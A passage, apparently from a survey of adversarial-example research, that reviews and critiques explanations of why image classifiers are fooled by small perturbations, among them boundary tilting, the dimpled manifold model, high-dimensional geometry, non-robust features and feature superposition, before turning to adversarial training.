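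Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt of a classifier for MNIST 3s and 7s as the angle between its weights and the difference between the two classes' average images. The tilt depended on regularisation, which here means how far training favours a wide margin over fitting every example. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so some tilt improves accuracy. With weak regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights began to look like random noise.

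Overfitting of this kind is a less convincing explanation for deep networks, which have adversarial examples even when they classify new photographs very well.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that ordinary training pulls the boundary towards the data. They imagine the photographs as a flat horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with clusters of cats and guacamole scattered across it. The network learns a boundary that runs almost parallel to the sheet, just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than one made of vertical walls, which would have to wind around all the clusters.

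According to the model, this happens in two phases. At first, the boundary lies well above the sheet in some places and well below it in others. Training pushes it towards the sheet wherever it is on the wrong side of a training example, and otherwise moves it little. In this *clinging phase*, the boundary quickly moves close to the whole sheet. In the slower *dimpling phase*, it develops shallow dents that put each cluster on its correct side. The dents can stay shallow if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction. A short vertical step is then enough to change the class, and the resulting image is off the sheet and does not look like guacamole.

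Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. They also measured the average distance from test images to the boundary for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The distance fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This matches their model, but the distance was already small before training, so clinging explains only part of why the boundary lies so close to the images.

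To test whether adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction also has a high ratio, about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for a $k$-dimensional manifold among $n$ input values, because most directions lead off a low-dimensional surface. They also ran PGD searches that could move only along the manifold.

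| Dataset | $n$ | $k$ | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Distance of on-manifold examples, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but they are closer to perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10. The last column leads to the same conclusion. Fawzi and colleagues showed that restricting a search to a random $k$-dimensional subspace also multiplies the distance by about $\sqrt{n/k}$. Searching along the manifold was therefore easier on MNIST and ImageNet than the model's steep vertical slopes would suggest. Searches that could only move off the manifold needed just 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones, which is also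 to be expected when nearly all directions lead off it.

The autoencoders only roughly approximated the real manifold. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues trained them on only two classes each. They reported that the reconstruction of a CIFAR-10 photograph was an average L2 distance of 7.9 from the original, while an ordinary adversarial example was only about 0.3 away.

The appearance of the perturbations supports the model better. On-manifold changes altered recognisable features: one opened the loops of an 8 to make it a 2, and another shortened a plane's wings and coloured it like a bird. Off-manifold changes looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were mostly too small to see. The model does not yet explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues call its main open problem.

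### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If adversarial examples existed only off the manifold, a defence could look for off-manifold inputs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) distinguished on-manifold from off-manifold adversarial examples and, according to Shamir and colleagues, regarded the on-manifold ones as generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on possible natural inputs. For photographs, the distinction depends on how good the approximation of the manifold is.

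Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this difficulty by using artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, tested it on another 20 million and found no errors.

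They then ran PGD on the network, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on the same sphere and kept its true label. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Natural-looking data can thus contain adversarial examples that a test set of millions misses. When the data had fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors after enough training.

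A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its boundary has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} a_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient $a_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on one million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about $10^{-20}$. In a random point, all coordinates have similar sizes, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel. An attacker can instead shift the point's length into the coordinates with the worst coefficients, where nothing cancels.

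Training did not reliably remove these errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct coefficients, further training lowered the average loss but made the worst-case loss much higher, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The training loss averages over typical points, so minimizing it does little to keep every coefficient in range. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same type of network reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

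### From a small error rate to nearby errors

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on these spheres, any classifier with a small but constant error rate has errors close to most points. Let $E$ be the misclassified part of the inner sphere, and let μ be its share of the sphere. The proof first uses a known geometric theorem to show that, among sets of this size, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the set is greatest when the set is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.

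Even a small cap comes close to most points in high dimensions. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Whichever pole the cap surrounds, most points therefore lie close to the corresponding equator. To contain a share μ of the sphere, the cap must begin at a height of $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The average distance $d(E)$ to the nearest error is therefore at most about

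$$d(E) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For an error rate of 1%, α is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Robustness improves very slowly with accuracy. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises α to 4.75, which only doubles the distance in 500 dimensions, to 0.21.

To compare trained networks with this limit, the group used three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. In all 60 networks, the errors were on average nearly as far away as the error rate allowed. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters, yet it followed the same curve as the simple quadratic network. On this dataset, the existence of some errors is enough to explain why they lie so close to the data, and they can be moved substantially further away only by making them much rarer.

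### Why natural images need not obey the bound

The argument assumes that the data is spread evenly in all directions. Photographs and digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the position of the errors matters as well as their number. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST with two hypothetical sets of errors, each containing everything beyond a flat cut. When the cut was perpendicular to a direction in which digits vary most, the set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.6. When the cut was perpendicular to a direction with little variation, the set contained 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance was 0.084.

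The second set has the same geometry as boundary tilting, with errors that are very rare but close to almost every digit. An ordinary convolutional network fell between the two, with an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. The high-dimensional bound allows a much greater distance at that error rate, so it does not explain why the network's errors are so close.

Other theorems claim that adversarial examples are inevitable even for a classifier without errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* restates one by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs with $n$ values between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns a class less than half of the input space, a random input from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

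$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class in the space. For a class spread evenly over the whole space, $U = 1$, and a distance of ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, this distance equals a change of about two thirds of a brightness step per value.

Real classes, however, occupy a tiny part of the space, so their density is very high. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimated the volume of image classes by enclosing each one in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about $e^{-0.80\,n}$ at 32 × 32 pixels and $e^{-2.91\,n}$ at 96 × 96 pixels. The density must be at least the inverse of the volume, so at 32 × 32 pixels the formula gives a probability above zero only if ε exceeds about 28, which is more than the typical distance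 of 23 between two images of random static.

The estimate is rough, because it uses around 30,000 altered copies per class, made from only 300 seed photographs. The copies may miss much of the real variety. But the 0.80 in the exponent would have to fall below 0.002 for the inevitability theorem to apply to a change of length 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit for such images. This does not prove that a robust classifier exists, since that also depends on how well separated the classes are.

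### What happens as images get larger

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* then tested the effect of image size. Its June 2026 experiments use three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images, which the networks classify by generator. Each image appears at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Four types of network were trained on each collection at each resolution, either normally or with one of three defences, giving 192 trained networks. PGD stopped as soon as it changed an image's label. The experimenters recorded the mean squared change per value at which PGD had changed the network's label for 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

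For the most robust network at each resolution, this threshold fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension grows. Whether that is true depends on the measure, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one. The total L2 length of the change is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values, and it grew in all three cases:

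| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.000071 | 0.0000033 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The boundary was therefore further away in absolute distance, but reaching it took a smaller change to each pixel. The change per pixel better indicates what a person would notice. This measure stayed the same when Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits by interpolation, but the larger photographs contain real additional detail that both a network and an attacker can use. This difference may explain the conflicting results, although the networks and tasks differed too.

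Targeted attacks needed more distortion than untargeted ones, but not dramatically more. For seeds, the mean squared change was on average 3.8 times as large at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times as large at the highest. For AI-generated images, the ratio did not fall steadily with resolution and was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. The paper also proves that the extra distance needed to reach a particular class stays bounded as the input grows, but the proof relies on the same assumption about density, which real images violate. The paper leaves open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

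### The inputs that a network confidently accepts

How close the decision boundary lies to the data may depend more on the dimension of a network's class regions than on the dimension of its input. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, which they call the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. They argue that if this set extends in almost every direction, it fills so much of the input space that any image of another class lies close to it.

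To sample this confident region, they start from an image of random static. They raise the probability of the chosen class by gradient ascent, clip the pixels to their valid range after each step, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. With up to a million samples per class, they estimate the region's dimension from the variances $v_j$ along its main directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

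This *participation ratio* counts the directions that contribute substantially to the variation. Three equal variances, with all others zero, give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives a lower bound on the dimension.

For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. On ImageNet, the confident regions of a standard ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs had about 20.

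Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They sampled images whose similarity to a text prompt was at least 0.6, although natural photographs typically reach only about 0.3. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the samples looked like static and had a participation ratio above 135,000. A control prompt of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave a statistically indistinguishable dimension, so the high dimension does not reflect the richness of the concept.

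The comparison with natural images exaggerates the gap between networks and people. A person would recognise a bedroom in a drawing or in a photograph with a little noise on every pixel, so the set of images that people accept is much broader than a collection of photographs. If a network's confident region contains any input, it has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, because small enough changes in any direction leave the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread.

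### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They represent the confident region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of its radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, two independent random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in squared distance on average. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions, if the image lies outside it.

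For $D = 3{,}072$ and a low-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, while the formula gives about 11 for the radii they used. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows a change with a squared length of at most about 3, which is smaller than either figure. The model explains why a region with more dimensions tends to be nearer, but it does not predict distances as short as those of real adversarial examples.

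### Correlation and cause

If high-dimensional confident regions make networks vulnerable, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for natural images. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random static to the confident region rose from near zero to about 600. For one class, they repeated the search from natural images and found distances that were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from static. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The paper presents these relationships in plots, without correlation coefficients.

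In the most robust networks, a few classes also produced recognisable samples. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most other samples looked like noise.

These correlations do not show that the dimension is the cause of the robustness. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, and adversarial training could reduce it and improve robustness separately. Robustness could also be the cause. A network that ignores small changes to static needs a larger change before it becomes confident, and this alone would make the samples less like static.

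The sampling method makes the second correlation hard to interpret for a similar reason. Random static varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If the search has to move only a short way, its end points keep nearly all of that variation. A short distance therefore produces a high participation ratio, so the two measurements are not independent tests of the theory.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 may contribute too. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Reaching the threshold therefore takes unusually strong evidence in robust networks but not in ordinary ones. Comparing the networks at their own typical confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

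One network also weakens the claim that robustness requires low dimension. Its robust accuracy was 43%, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can thus resist attacks on a substantial share of images while some of its confident regions extend in nearly every direction.

A stronger test would train networks to have lower-dimensional confident regions, without showing them adversarial examples, and then measure their robustness. In a related experiment, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026, *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*) trained small fully connected networks one layer at a time, with a loss that controls the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than a network with ordinary training. But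 the experiment changed the geometry of the hidden layers rather than the dimension of the confident regions in input space, and a one-step attack such as FGSM can fail because of gradient masking.

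## The learned features that the search exploits

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often change patterns that help to predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, the network can learn to use the texture as well as the ears. An attacker can then swap the texture without a person noticing.

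### Useful features that flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

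A *non-robust feature* here means one that helps predict the label but stops doing so when an attacker makes small changes to the input. Suppose one input value always equals the label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and another always equals $0.01\,y$. Both predict the label perfectly. If the first feature is the first value and the second feature is the second value multiplied by 100, then $y f(x) = 1$ for both. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.02 can lower this to 0.98 for the first feature and to −1 for the second. The second feature is therefore non-robust, but training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using it.

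The definition is very broad. The score of any accurate but vulnerable two-class network meets it, because the score predicts the label and flips under a small change. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a useful robust feature combined with a useless sensitive one also qualifies. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is an example, since its score predicts the class from one input value but can be flipped by changing another that carries no information about the class. To support the claim, an experiment has to show that the part of the image the attacker changes carries information about the label.

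### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images whose labels matched only the perturbations:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave every training image a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every dog had the target "frog".
3. They used 100 steps of PGD to push each image towards its target, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread over the whole image, this is about 2.3 of 255 brightness steps per value.
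4. They labelled each changed image with its target. To a person, the new training set consists of dogs labelled "frog" and other apparent mistakes.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. They tested the new network on unchanged test images with their true labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs from ImageNet into nine classes, with an L2 budget of 3. The new networks had the following accuracies on unchanged test images:

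| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with the next class as the target on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

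The version with random targets gives higher accuracies but is harder to interpret, because a perturbation towards "frog" might contain a faint trace of the features that make a frog recognisable, and the new network could learn from that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of this version's 88% accuracy.

The next-class version is better protected against this. Its visible features consistently indicate the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would call test dogs "frog" and score close to zero. The trained network's actual accuracy of 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that the perturbations contain something else that generalises.

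A control experiment supports this. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations in the next-class version, the new network gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images. It gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned from the visible content. With perturbations from the ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% for the true labels and 16.2% for the shifted ones. Small changes to an image and a new label therefore produce the result only when the perturbations come from a network that uses non-robust features.

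### Removing the features from the data

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make networks more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit these features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training image, they took another image at random, altered it until the network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations for both, and gave it the first image's label. The altered image had the features that this network uses, but its other features came from an unrelated image and did not predict the label.

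Ordinary training on these filtered images produced a partly robust network:

| Training | Unchanged images | Search at L2 budget 0.25 | Search at L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Searches of up to 2,500 PGD steps did not substantially lower the robust accuracy at the smaller budget, so the improvement was not due to stopping the search too early. The same training method can therefore produce a vulnerable or a fairly robust network, depending on the training images. But the filter came from adversarial training, so the experiment does not show how to make a network robust without it.

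### Why adversarial examples transfer

The claim also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern in the data predicts the label, networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that changes the pattern will affect them all. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a network with examples made for another network trained on the other half of MNIST.

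Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network architectures. They trained each on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the next-class images were also fooled more often. This fits the idea that they pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, although five architectures are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

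### Objections to the claim

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not depend on useful features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he designed the perturbations not to transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. They accept that such examples exist, but say that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages networks from using them. Together, the results suggest that some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data while others exploit accidents of a particular network. They also fit the explanation of transfer, because the perturbations without useful features did not transfer.

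The dimpled manifold model offers a geometric interpretation of the relabelling experiment. In that model, natural images lie on a sheet, and the first network's boundary runs just below the cats and just above the guacamole. A perturbed cat labelled "guacamole" lies slightly below the boundary, and perturbed guacamole labelled "cat" lies slightly above it, so the boundary separates the relabelled images by their new labels. If the second network learns a similar boundary from these images, it will also classify unchanged cats and guacamole correctly. On this interpretation, the perturbations give the second network information about where the first network's boundary lies, and they need not contain any pattern that distinguishes cats from guacamole in nature.

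This reading requires the extra assumption that the boundary close to the sheet is easier to learn. Otherwise, the second network in the next-class version could fit its training images by their visible content, and would then misclassify every test image. The formal definition does not distinguish the two accounts, because an image's height above the dimpled boundary is itself a useful feature that flips under a small change.

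The experiment also tests the features on only one task. Both networks learned to sort images into the same classes through the same kind of training, so the accuracies do not show that the features would help a network trained for a different task.

### Three features in two dimensions

The claim about non-robust features concerns the data and does not describe how a network stores what it learns. Research on the inner workings of networks suggests that they often store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The network reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

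$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is *interference* from the other features. It vanishes if all directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ such directions. Interference usually stays small because most features are absent from any one input, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that rarely occur in natural inputs.

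Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an arrangement of three features in two dimensions that shows the effect:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = (0.71, -0.71)$$

Suppose each feature is the evidence for one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest reading. An input has strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so class 2 is correct. An attacker then raises only the third feature, by 0.1:

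| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Reading before | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Strength after | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reading after | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The network now predicts class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. In three dimensions, with the directions at right angles, the readings would equal the strengths and the change would not affect the prediction. The arrangement of the directions also matters. If $v_3$ were (0.71, 0.71), the same change would raise the readings for classes 1 and 2 equally and leave their order unchanged.

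### Tests in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes a network vulnerable. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Because it does not classify, they measured vulnerability by how much a small perturbation increased the reconstruction error. They capped the perturbation's L2 norm at 10% of the average input norm.

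Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying the share of features present in each input. When features rarely occur together, interference does little harm and the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With an attack designed for this type of network, the correlation was about 0.99. Varying the share of features also changed the data they tested each network on. They argue that this should have weakened the trend, because inputs with fewer active features give an attacker fewer ways to affect the output.

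They then intervened in the other direction, by training networks adversarially on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters.

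Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the most total evidence is correct. They could therefore recompute the correct class after every perturbation and count only real adversarial examples. The network passes the evidence through a linear layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction predicted from the interference between features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD should find it whether or not the features interfere.

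The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell sharply:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

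More classes also make the task harder, but this cannot explain the whole decline. Robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions, compared with 75.8% with four classes in two dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions.

The same toy network offers a possible explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied which input values tended to be active together, trained networks from different random starts, and tested one network's adversarial examples on another. When the values were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of the examples transferred. When the values came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations covered all classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically and 98% transferred. This is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues,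 in which networks also share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. He used the same type of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its stored direction had almost no length. Adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsity levels he reports, which he chose from the range where the effect was consistent.

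To find out which features disappear, he multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. Strong features account for most of the average input length, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of that length, or around 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could easily overwrite it, and leaving it out adds very little to the reconstruction error. The task also has no class labels, so the weak features are not useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but it does not show that image networks discard the features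 from the relabelling experiment.

### Tests in image networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in an image network, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets. They trained *sparse autoencoders* to rebuild each hidden layer's activity from a few directions, chosen from a large learned collection. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors for a given number of directions.

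Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. One alternative is that robust networks activate fewer features per image, which would make the networks' activity easier to rebuild from eight or 32 directions even if the features did not overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial examples activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 directions were active for ordinary images, 128 after FGSM and 351 after PGD. The increase under PGD fits an attack that works through many interfering features. The experiment does not show that the extra features caused the wrong label, because they could also be a result of it. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not test whether reducing it makes an image network more robust.

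Stevinson and colleagues came closer by controlling the width of the layer just before the class scores. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 and other image collections. They compared how a perturbation changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlap between class directions. In one case, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer because it made the network use fewer of the available dimensions.

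These correlations show that interference influences which scores an attack moves. They do not show that it makes the attack possible, and the robust accuracies suggest that in this layer it is not necessary:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Unchanged images | Search at L-infinity budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

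Stevinson and colleagues present this as evidence against the explanation that narrow networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with the width of the layer, while robust accuracy hardly changed. The same figures are also evidence against a large role for interference in the final layer. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy increased by only about two points. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

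The explanation of transfer is also less certain for image networks. The classes were arranged in similar ways in networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, as the explanation requires. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement varied randomly between runs, so a shared arrangement in the final layer could not explain transfer between those networks.

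### Errors or regularities that people do not perceive

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether non-robust features are errors or real regularities that people cannot perceive. He compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, but people expect future emeralds to be green. Goodman found no formal reason to prefer "green", because it can just as well be defined in terms of "grue". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because their practices already rely on it.

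The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped human perception to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to dismiss others. In the relabelling experiment, features that people do not notice predicted the labels of new photographs. Buckner suggests that such features might also help explain why networks outperform people at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. If so, science could make better predictions by relying on features that nobody understands, though people might not regard the results as explanations.

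Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, but the formal definition requires only that a small change can flip the feature. Some features that fool networks may be partly visible to people. He cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a network had given to images that looked like nonsense.

A feature can be predictive without belonging to the objects in the picture. Buckner compares some features to lens flares, which can help predict where a light source is but come from the camera rather than the scene. He calls for a theory of such artifacts in deep learning, so that researchers can distinguish them from real but unfamiliar properties. Transfer between networks is not enough to tell them apart, since an artifact that many networks produce would transfer too. Interference between superposed features may be such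 an artifact, because it depends on how a network stores its features as well as on the photograph.

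## Training and smoothing against the search

A developer can try to stop a network from depending on the patterns behind adversarial examples, whether those patterns are real regularities or artifacts. *Adversarial training* runs the search during training and teaches the network to classify the images it finds correctly. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which allows a proof that sufficiently small changes to the input won't alter the result. Both methods usually reduce accuracy, and both change the function that an explanation has to describe.

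### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

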